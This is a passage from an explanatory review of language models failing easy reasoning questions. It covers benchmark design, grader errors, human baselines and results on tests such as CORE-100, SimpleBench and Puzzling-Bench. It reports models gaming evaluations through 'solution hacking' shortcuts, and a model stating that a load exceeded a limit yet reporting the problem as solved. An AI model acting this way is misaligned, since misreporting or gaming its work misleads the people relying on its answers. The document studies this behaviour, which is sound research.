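Li and colleagues audited this practice on 480 answers from which a program had already extracted the model's choice. GPT-5.4 graded each answer twice. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it agreed with the program on all 480. When it also received the note about the constraint, it agreed on all 360 answers to versions where the constraint applied, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to versions where it did not apply. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers in that second group as wrong, despite having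 been given the correct answer.

This mistake would make almost any model appear to over-activate constantly. HOB's grader received a note saying that the constraint had been removed, but two people who regraded some of its work still agreed with it less often on the versions without a constraint (87% and 75% of the time) than on the others (89% to 97%).

A grading problem might also partly explain a surprising earlier result. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested the same four kinds of prompt on ten models, using an earlier set of 100 scenarios and an AI grader. It reported that the prompts lowered accuracy on the versions without the constraint by 42 to 48 points on average. On CORE-100, where a program read the choices, most of the changes were under five points. The AI grader could have caused the larger drop by applying the constraint even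 to versions without it, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the same grader gave much higher marks when there was no added prompt. The paper also lists an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible, so its figures should be treated with caution.

### Newer models and impossible designs

CORE-100 covers models as of July 2026. In October, Yang and Wang (2026) tested several newer ones on questions about steel beams and spinning disks, in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They set each load or speed a known percentage above or below the point at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. Calculating that point takes engineering knowledge, but the last step is simply to recognize that part of the question has no answer if the load or speed is above the limit. The valid and impossible designs come from the same generator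 but are not matched pairs, so only the overall rates are comparable.

In the main test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 38 impossible designs and none of the 38 valid ones, for a selectivity of 1. Two other models show why the valid designs matter. GPT-6-Luna rejected 29 of the impossible designs and Claude Opus 5 only 10, so Luna seems almost three times as good. But Luna also rejected 18 valid designs, and Opus 5 rejected none:

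$$S_{\text{Luna}} = \frac{29}{38} - \frac{18}{38} \approx 0.29, \qquad S_{\text{Opus 5}} = \frac{10}{38} - 0 \approx 0.26$$

Opus 5 accepted impossible designs that it could recognize as impossible when asked directly. It accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when the question asked for a full set of results. In 10 of those 21 replies, it wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit but still reported the problem as solved. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the same loads and speeds were possible, it rejected all 40 and did not wrongly reject any of 40 valid designs.

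They also tried a prompt that awarded one point for a correct answer, deducted nine for a wrong one and gave zero for declining. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, again with no false alarms. Under the same prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beams, up from none.

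## Ambiguous questions, human baselines and faulty grading

Pairing questions does not help if the answer marked correct is debatable. Some reported failures may come from unclear questions, wrong answer keys or unfair comparisons with people. Some reported successes may be just as misleading.

### Whether the car-wash question is ambiguous

People seldom ask a question when its answer is obvious to them. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and saying what is relevant, and interpret the words accordingly. Someone whose dirty car is parked at home has no reason to ask whether to walk to the car wash. A listener who takes the question as sincere may therefore suppose that walking is a real option, perhaps because the car is already there or a relative is bringing it, and "walk" would then be good advice.

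This is a reasonable account of what a person might mean, but it fits few of the models' answers. Most of the wrong answers that Wunderlich quotes don't mention where the car is. The clearest exception is Claude Opus 4.5's advice to walk there and then drive the car through the wash.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* provides a more direct test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave the correct answer, to drive, in 20 trials of the question alone. When the prompt also gave the car's model, location and parking status, it did so in 6 of 20. When the prompt instead made it write out the situation, task, action and result, without adding any facts about the car, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. If uncertainty about the car's location had been the main problem, the extra facts should have helped more than the writing exercise. The test covers only one model, but the difference between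 6 and 17 is unlikely to be chance.

Some test questions are ambiguous. One of the car-wash questions in HOB, as Li and colleagues print it, states only that the car wash is 50 meters from the person's front door and asks whether to walk or drive. It never mentions washing a car, yet the answer key gives "drive", so a model that sensibly answered "walk" would be marked wrong. This is the strong-cue version in its family, and the medium and weak versions also leave out the goal. Accuracy on such sets rose as the cue weakened. If other families have the same flaw, part of that rise may come from models giving reasonable answers to incomplete questions.

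The best reply to the objection that the questions are ambiguous is to let people decide which ones are clear, as Li and colleagues did for CORE-100. Their raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither". The famous car-wash scenario failed this check, so the objection is partly right about it. But models also missed the constraint in scenarios that passed, such as the one about new tires.

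### Announcing a trick

If models fail because they take the question as sincere, telling them it is a puzzle should help. One user reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered correctly after being told it was taking an intelligence test, but did not say how many trials they ran or how the model did without the hint.

Wu and colleagues tried something similar on their 1,145 impossible requests. Warning the two models they tested that the request might contain an impossible premise made both avoid the trap more often, and telling them to check first whether the task was feasible helped even more. These results are equally consistent with the models having given the user the benefit of the doubt and with their not having checked. The test has no sensible requests, so the models could have improved just by objecting to more requests of any kind.

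Expecting a trick can also cause errors. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the lookalikes, which have plain, literal answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. Every other model kept using riddle-style reasoning on a substantial share of the lookalikes. Claude Opus 4.6 also chose driving in all ten of Wunderlich's runs and never missed a constraint in CORE-100. A habit of looking for tricks may have contributed to both results.

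Saying that a question contains a trick therefore clarifies the task but also changes it. Someone who needs advice because they missed the catch wouldn't know to give that warning.

### The survey of 10,000 people

A common response to the car-wash test was that people would fail it too. To find out, Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question. They had to choose "drive" or "walk", and 71.5% chose "drive".

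The human score of 71.5% is far above the models' average of 20%, but it is low for a question that Wunderlich says any human would get right instinctively. The write-up also says 48 of the 53 models did worse than people, but by its own results seven models scored above 71.5%, which leaves 46.

Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten runs, was about as reliable as the average person. The human figure of 71.5% comes from 10,000 respondents and has a sampling error of less than one percentage point, whereas seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The two figures also measure different things, because GPT-5 answered the question repeatedly and each person answered it once. The survey could have reached 71.5% even if most people would always choose "drive" and the rest would always choose "walk".

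How Rapidata finds its respondents also matters. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, the company reaches people through apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, where they can do a short task instead of watching an ad. Its chief executive, Jason Corkill, says 50% to 60% choose the task. They aren't paid, so they have no financial reason to cheat, but they also have little reason to think hard before returning to the app. Respondents also come from different countries, and some may have misread the question.

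*Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026) measured how careful such respondents are by comparing them with people on Prolific, a platform that pays participants. Both groups answered 300 easy questions by choosing which of two pictures matched a short text. Individual answers were right 91.6% of the time on Rapidata and 98.0% on Prolific. Rapidata ran the comparison itself, but the result favors Prolific.

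These figures allow a rough estimate of how much carelessness affected the car-wash survey. Someone who picks one of two pictures at random is right half the time, so an error rate of 8.4% could mean that 16.8% of the answers were random. If the same share of the car-wash answers were random, the share *x* of attentive people who chose "drive" would satisfy

$$0.715 = 0.168 \times 0.5 + 0.832\,x, \qquad x \approx 0.76$$

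Careless readers might see "50 meters" and press "walk" instead of choosing at random. If all of them did, *x* would be 0.715 / 0.832, or about 86%. On either assumption, at least 14% of attentive people chose walking. This is only an illustration, because the picture questions are a different task, but it suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all the wrong answers.

The survey recorded people's choices but not their reasons. Some of those who chose "walk" may have overlooked the car, while others may have assumed it was already there. The result therefore supports the claim that people make this mistake too, but it can't show how many made it for the same reason as the models.

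### Small groups and selected questions

Many human baselines come from far fewer people. SimpleBench's had nine participants, so one person scoring 45 points below the others would lower the average by five points. Volunteers who enjoy puzzles may also do better than the general public.

Selecting questions by human agreement creates a different bias, which a larger set of questions does not remove. Suppose that people have an 80% chance of answering any question in a large pool correctly, and that researchers keep only the questions that at least four of five raters get right. The chances that all five and exactly four are right are

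$$0.8^5 \approx 0.328 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.410$$

The raters' average score on the questions that remain is then

$$\frac{0.328 \times 1 + 0.410 \times 0.8}{0.328 + 0.410} \approx 0.89$$

Their score has risen from 80% to 89%, although nobody has become better at the task. New raters would still get 80% of the same questions right. Li and colleagues call CORE-100's human score optimistic because it has this bias. Real questions differ in difficulty, so part of such a rise can be genuine because the remaining questions are easier. Separating the two effects would require a second group of raters.

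Selecting questions that a model fails has the opposite effect, because some of those failures happened by chance and would not recur. Wu and colleagues selected their requests partly this way and did not test people on them, so there is no human score to compare with Claude Opus 4.7's 54.8%.

BrainBench has no formal human baseline either. Tang wrote the questions so that an average adult should answer correctly within seconds and the right answer would not be a matter of opinion. But the car-wash survey shows that many people can get a question wrong even when it seems trivial to its author. One BrainBench question asks whether someone with a dead car battery should drive to the auto parts store or have a battery brought to them, but a person with a second car could reasonably drive.

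### Wrong answer keys

An answer can also be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 popular tests that researchers considered nearly solved. A model could score 95% on such a test either by answering every question correctly when the key is wrong for 5% of them, or by getting 5% wrong when the key is perfect. Once models reach 90% to 95%, people often assume the remaining errors are faults in the test and move on to harder tests.

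To tell these cases apart, the researchers gave the questions to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In one problem, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the task is to find how many bags there are, but the answer key listed 2. Another describes ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A third is about a curve but omits its equations.

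They removed 662 of the 3,662 questions, including 352 from a single test about images, and called the cleaned versions "platinum benchmarks". They removed about 9% of their samples from GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school math problems. For most of the 15 tests, faults in the test caused more than half of the apparent model failures.

Some failures were real, however. On most of the cleaned tests, no model got every question right. One question describes a person who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, said "it" was the pen. The right answer is the coffee, since pens normally contain ink and that would be no reason to regret the stirring. The researchers also found that when a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Because people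 had already checked the questions, wrong answer keys could not explain such a regular pattern.

If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody inspects the question, so the method misses the error. The reviewers also looked mainly at questions that models had failed, so any leniency would have favored the models. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not fail in the same ways, but the original tests still contain the faults.

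A correct key does not guarantee correct grading either, as the audit of AI graders by Li and colleagues showed.

### Famous questions in the training data

Articles and discussions about a famous question, such as the car-wash one, usually include its answer and an explanation. Developers train later models on text collected from the web, so those models can learn to associate the question with the answer "drive". Developers may also add the question to the training data on purpose.

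A small calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be one that takes account of the car or one that does not. The first kind answers correctly 95% of the time, and the second kind 20% of the time. After one correct answer, the probability that the model takes account of the car is the first figure below. If the second kind has memorized the answer and is now right 90% of the time, the probability is only the second figure:

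$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 0.83 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

Once a question becomes famous, a correct answer goes from fairly good evidence of a model's ability to almost none. A wrong answer is still informative, because the model failed despite any help from its training data.

Private questions avoid most of this problem because developers can't collect unpublished text. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it, and outsiders can't check a private test for ambiguity or wrong answer keys. Anyone can inspect newly written public questions, but they become less useful as they spread, so BrokenArXiv replaces its questions every month.

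CORE-100's questions were new when the ten models answered them. Li and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch before testing any model on it, so anyone can verify that the questions did not change afterwards. Five months after the car-wash question became famous, several models still left the object behind in new scenarios of the same kind, so any training on the original question had evidently not fixed the general error in those models. If a model learned the general rule from the car-wash discussion and applied it only where it belonged, that would be an improvement rather than contamination.

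### Right answers by the wrong method

Besides recalling a correct answer from memory, a model can reach one by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) studies this behavior and calls it "solution hacking". The model might guess a formula and check that it fits, or see a pattern in a few cases and assume that it always holds. One model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed".

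Whether a method is a shortcut depends on the problem. Trying every possibility is a valid proof if the list is complete, but stopping at the first one that fits is valid only if no others could fit. The line can be hard to draw, and Ren and colleagues' main example is doubtful. The problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. A model estimated that they were near 200,162, searched the numbers around it and found six that worked. The researchers count this as a hack, but every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so finding six primes with the right product proves that they are the answer.

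Experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry labeled 300 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to build an automatic detector, in which three models vote on each solution. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. The table covers only the two harder groups, and its third column shows the share of each model's correct answers that the detector flagged.

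| Model | Correct answers | Flagged share of correct answers | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Of the 11 models, GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers but falls to third place when flagged solutions don't count. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second, but it may have had an advantage. It was one of the three judges, and because no model judged its own work, only the other two voted on its solutions and both had to agree. Most other models needed just two votes out of three to be flagged. (The researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was also in the test and came fourth on both measures.)

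The detector agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts they had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the valid solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, but that holds only if shortcuts are common. If the true share of shortcuts is *h*, a detector with these error rates flags

$$0.61h + 0.17(1 - h)$$

This is less than *h* only when *h* is above about 30%. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed cases and the detector overstates the problem. With these error rates, GPT-5.5's 21% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. The real false-alarm rate is probably below 17% in ordinary use, because the labeled sample was chosen to include many suspicious solutions. So the published rates could be too high or too low, and small differences between models mean little.

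The researchers also told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. On a set of hard problems, the strictest prompt cut flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%. Correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were correct and not flagged also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, when it should have risen if the models could solve these problems without shortcuts. Most of the drop in correct answers came from shortcuts, but about two-fifths came from solutions that the detector had accepted, so the prompt also stopped the models from giving some good answers.

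## Whether stronger models and longer reasoning remove the errors

Most of the tests described so far measured each model once, so they can't show whether newer models make fewer of these errors. That requires giving the same questions to new models as they are released. Even then, average accuracy may rise while one kind of error hardly changes, and a model may answer a question correctly more often without answering it correctly every time.

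### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

SimpleBench has results covering about two years. It contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording, most of them private. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects test results, counts 213 questions with six options each in its summary, *SimpleBench*. A model's score is its average accuracy over five attempts at each question.

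The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a web browser company, each of them answered 25 randomly selected questions, and all were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, scored half that.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 25.1% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
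| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | – | 83.7% |

The figures up to November 2025 come from the test's leaderboard. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks such leaderboards in a newsletter, recorded Claude Fable 5 overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro (79.6%) with a score of 81.9%, which SimpleBench's own page also gives. The September figure comes from Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard, which Tabbit says it could not recheck. That copy also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

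Between o1-preview and Claude Fable 5.1, the share of wrong answers fell from 58% to 13%. The lowest scores suggest that something, such as a salient cue, drew the early models to the wrong options. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, while random guessing would give about 17%, and a model is very unlikely to score that far below chance by luck over more than 1,000 answers.

The evidence that models now beat people is much weaker. Nine people with 25 questions each gave 225 answers, so the standard error of their average is at least

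$$\sqrt{\frac{0.837 \times 0.163}{225}} \approx 0.025$$

The error in the human score is larger if some of the nine people were much better at these questions than others. Claude Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead is about the size of that error, and the model's score is uncertain too. Humans no longer have their earlier 42-point lead, but it is too early to say that models are ahead.

The standard prompt may also help the models by telling them that they "always pick the most realistic answer", a hint that someone asking about a car wash would not give. SimpleBench reports that a prompt tailored to the test improved some early models' results only slightly, so the prompt's wording probably explains little of the rise.

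Scores vary widely between models available at the same time, which a list of record scores doesn't show. In November 2025, two new models on the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored 76.4% and 53.2%. Newer models also don't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 (56.7%), though that difference could be chance, and GPT-4o scored 17.8%, below the older GPT-4 Turbo. The SimpleBench team suspects that OpenAI optimized GPT-4o for math and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.

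### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

On another test, ARC-AGI-3, models caught up with people within eight months of its launch. The test puts an AI system into interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

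ARC-AGI-3 is only loosely related to the car-wash error, because its players have to discover the rules, while anyone who knows what a car wash is already has the fact that decides the answer. But it is a second case in which models stopped struggling with something people find easy, and it shows how much a score can depend on the test setup.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can carry over from one step to the next. The gap was wider for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%.

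The best score rose from under 1% to 70.3% without OpenAI's harness, so most of the improvement since March does not depend on it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's higher score to the harness, which is fair for the last 37 points.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that these scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so a low score can come from wasted moves as well as unfinished levels. The baseline was originally the second-best human player. ARC Prize reconsidered it after finding a level where one unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions.

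### Kinds of error that lag behind the average

SimpleBench's total score combines several kinds of question, so a model could score 86.6% and still miss most questions of one kind. Models' skills were this uneven in CORE-100 and BrokenArXiv. In CORE-100, GPT-5.4 often left the object behind but never missed another kind of constraint. In BrokenArXiv, Gemini 4 Argon handled false claims far worse than it answered research questions.

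These results are good evidence that some kinds of error are more common than a model's average suggests. But each result comes from one point in time, so they are not good evidence that these errors are disappearing more slowly than others. BrokenArXiv provides some evidence against a slower decline. In March 2026, models regularly claimed to prove its false statements, and by August the best model never did.

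*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks results down by type of puzzle. Its 23,777 puzzles come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post puzzles for one another and mark the correct answer. Nine models attempted the same 255 text puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 28.3%.

Sharma and colleagues call plain riddles the "solved genre". All nine models completed 193 puzzles without a technical error (usually a timeout). For 72 of the 75 riddles in that set, at least one model found the answer. That is a generous standard, because a user normally asks one model. GPT-6.1 Sol alone scored between 84% and 86% on riddles, rhymes and wordplay, so it missed about one in seven.

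For 17 of the 193 puzzles, no model found the solution. Many of these puzzles hide information in how they are presented, for example as a secret message inside ordinary text. People can fail such puzzles too, so a model that fails one has not necessarily missed a simple fact.

### Different models failing on the same puzzles

When GPT-6.1 Sol failed a puzzle, Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 73% of the time, although it failed only 28% of the puzzles overall. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two models' results overlapped on the 193 puzzles:

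| | Opus 5.5 right | Opus 5.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol right | 127 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol wrong | 12 | 33 |

If the failures were unrelated, both models would have been wrong on about 13 puzzles, not 33.

It is tempting to conclude that the two models share a blind spot, but differences in difficulty could produce the same numbers. Suppose that 30% of puzzles are hard and each model fails 80% of them, while each fails only 5% of the rest. Suppose also that within each group the failures are unrelated. A model's overall failure rate, and its failure rate on puzzles that the other model failed, are then

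$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.275 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.3 \times 0.8^2 + 0.7 \times 0.05^2}{0.275} \approx 0.70$$

This is close to the observed 28% and 73%, even though it assumes no shared flaw. Puzzles with more than one valid answer, which Sharma and colleagues put at about 5%, also make models fail together. Several models giving the same wrong answer, as they did when they recommended walking to the car wash, would be better evidence of a shared error.

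A second model is a less useful check on the first than its average accuracy suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 12 of the 45 puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol got wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18 of them, despite a lower overall score.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Models can also improve by reasoning for longer, and on easy questions they usually do. On SimpleBench, Kimi K2 scored 26.3% and its reasoning version 39.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 18.9% and its reasoning version 30.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained much less, going from 44.9% to 46.4% with thinking turned on. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because it uses the same model with one setting changed. The standard prompt already had models without reasoning training think step by step, so all three comparisons are between longer and shorter reasoning.

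Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. In the simplest task, each question mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Between the objects and the final question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, either mathematical statements, such as ones about probabilities, or pieces of computer code. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind.

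The experiments varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, the model ran with different limits or effort settings. In the natural setup, it reasoned without a set limit and answered each question five times, and the shorter answers were compared with the longer ones.

| Model | Distractors | Setup | Accuracy with little reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
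| Claude Opus 4 | math | both | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | code | controlled | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | five math | natural | 70% | 30% |

OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the math distractors, possibly because it wrote less. Its accuracy with the code distractors rose with more reasoning in the controlled setup.

Gema and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often started with the distractors, moved to the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. The models seemed to be trying to use every piece of information in the question, as they did with the irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp. Longer reasoning gave them more time to find a use for the distractors.

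Another version imitates famous paradoxes. One question describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models recognized the birthday paradox and started solving it. In the controlled setup, adding unrelated distractors raised accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the extra text making the paradox harder to recognize. Similarly, models solved the chameleon puzzle more often when it was given a new setting.

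A model that reasons for longer can also replace a good first guess with a worse one. In one experiment, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

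The controlled setup provides better evidence than the natural one. In the natural setup, a long answer may be the result of an error instead of its cause, because a model that makes a mistake early often writes more while trying to recover. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only in the natural setup. On a set of 200 logic puzzles, longer answers were also consistently worse in the natural setup, but results in the controlled one were mixed. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting questions is more convincing because it also occurred in the controlled setup, where the researchers set the limit.

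The effect also seems limited to certain tasks. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on four standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to its problems. Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks to find the decline, so their results show that longer reasoning can cause errors but don't show that it usually does.

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Results from 2026 suggest a similar mix of gains and losses, with the gains larger on average. In BrainBench, extended thinking raised the overall scores of two models by about three points but lowered some category scores. In a Google DeepMind test from November, extra reasoning helped on questions about text and symbols but helped far less on questions about images.

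### Answering correctly every time

SimpleBench's average scores are weak evidence of how consistently a model answers. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.6% over five runs. It would get that share of the questions right in all five runs if it always missed the same ones, but only about 49% if it had the same independent chance of error on every question.

Puzzling-Bench shows that a model's accuracy can stay nearly the same between runs even when it gets different puzzles wrong. Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 twice on more than 200 puzzles without changing the puzzle text. Accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. This happened even at a temperature of zero, although the harness added a timestamp to each prompt, so the inputs were not quite identical.

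Such changes between runs also make it harder to tell whether a newer model has lost an ability. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 13 of the 131 puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved, and solved 30 that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. A single model can fail about 13 puzzles in one run that it solved in another, so most of the 13 failures may not reflect a lost ability.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind test, measures consistency directly. It tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, arranged in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Under the strictest score, a family counts only if the model answers all four versions correctly in all four runs, a total of 16 correct answers.

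Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. On the strictest score, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%.

Some of that drop is simple arithmetic, because any score that requires 16 correct answers will be lower than one that requires a single answer. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only

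$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

of the families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in certain families and are therefore partly systematic.

Consistency also separates weak models from strong ones far better than the ability to succeed once. Among 12 representative models, the share of families solved at least once in four attempts ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the strictest score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Even small, fast models can usually find the right answer in a few tries, so reliability does lag behind ability, but it is much higher in stronger models. The models compared were available at about the same time, so these results do not show how quickly any one company's models have improved.

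These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. Miscounting the mugs in a picture is a different problem from recommending a walk to the car wash when the model has learned that the car must be there. On plain-text questions, the best models may therefore be inconsistent less often than the overall score implies.

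## Why the errors persist

The best models now answer most easy questions correctly, so an explanation of the remaining errors also has to allow for how many have disappeared. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can be true, because a miscounted letter and a forgotten car may have different causes. But the explanations lead to different predictions, for example about whether larger models should do better and whether asking the same question again should help.

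### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that training a model to predict the next token affects its performance even on tasks unrelated to prediction. They expected a model to be more accurate when the task is common in its training text and when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. For a task with a fixed procedure, such as decoding a cipher, none of these factors would affect the accuracy of a system that simply followed the procedure.

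As predicted, GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct output was a probable sequence of words. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

How common a task was also affected GPT-4's accuracy. A cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet is no more complicated than one that shifts it 12 places, but it is over 100 times as common online. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher. When given the 12-place version, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but wrong. It also correctly converted 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, which requires multiplying by 9/5 and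 adding 32. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A small calculation shows how a common answer can beat the right one. Suppose that in text about trips of 50 meters, advice to walk is 100 times as common as advice to drive, and that the mention of washing a car favors driving by 20 to 1. If a model combined the two as Bayes' rule does, the odds of walking would be

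$$\frac{100}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = 5$$

The model would favor walking by five to one even though it had taken the car wash into account. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so a model that multiplied odds would also produce the pattern in Li and colleagues' distance sweeps, where the goal of washing the car shifted the score by a roughly fixed amount. This doesn't prove that models work this way, since other mechanisms could produce the same curves.

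Reasoning training weakened the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But it did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, such as forming acronyms from the first letters of words (common) or the second letters (rare). Older models often did much worse on the rare version.

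That could mean the tasks had become too easy to show a difference. The researchers made one of them harder by having o1-preview sort only words that begin with *i*, and it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Rare versions could also take far more tokens even when accuracy was nearly the same, as on acronyms, where the model scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

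### Rare tasks and the size of the model

Rare versions of a task are often harder as well, so it is hard to isolate the effect of rarity. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), for example, made math problems less common by using longer numbers, decimals or base two. Each change could also make the arithmetic harder. The two ciphers are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the size of the shift.

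*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by controlling the frequency directly. The researchers trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters from scratch and inserted invented tasks into the training text. In one task, the model had to compare two tokens according to an order it could learn only from examples. The researchers varied the frequency of these examples from about 1,000 per batch of training text to one every ten batches. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so memorizing the training examples was not enough.

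Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a network has room for a limited number of features, meaning useful patterns. Each feature has a utility

$$u = \pi\lambda$$

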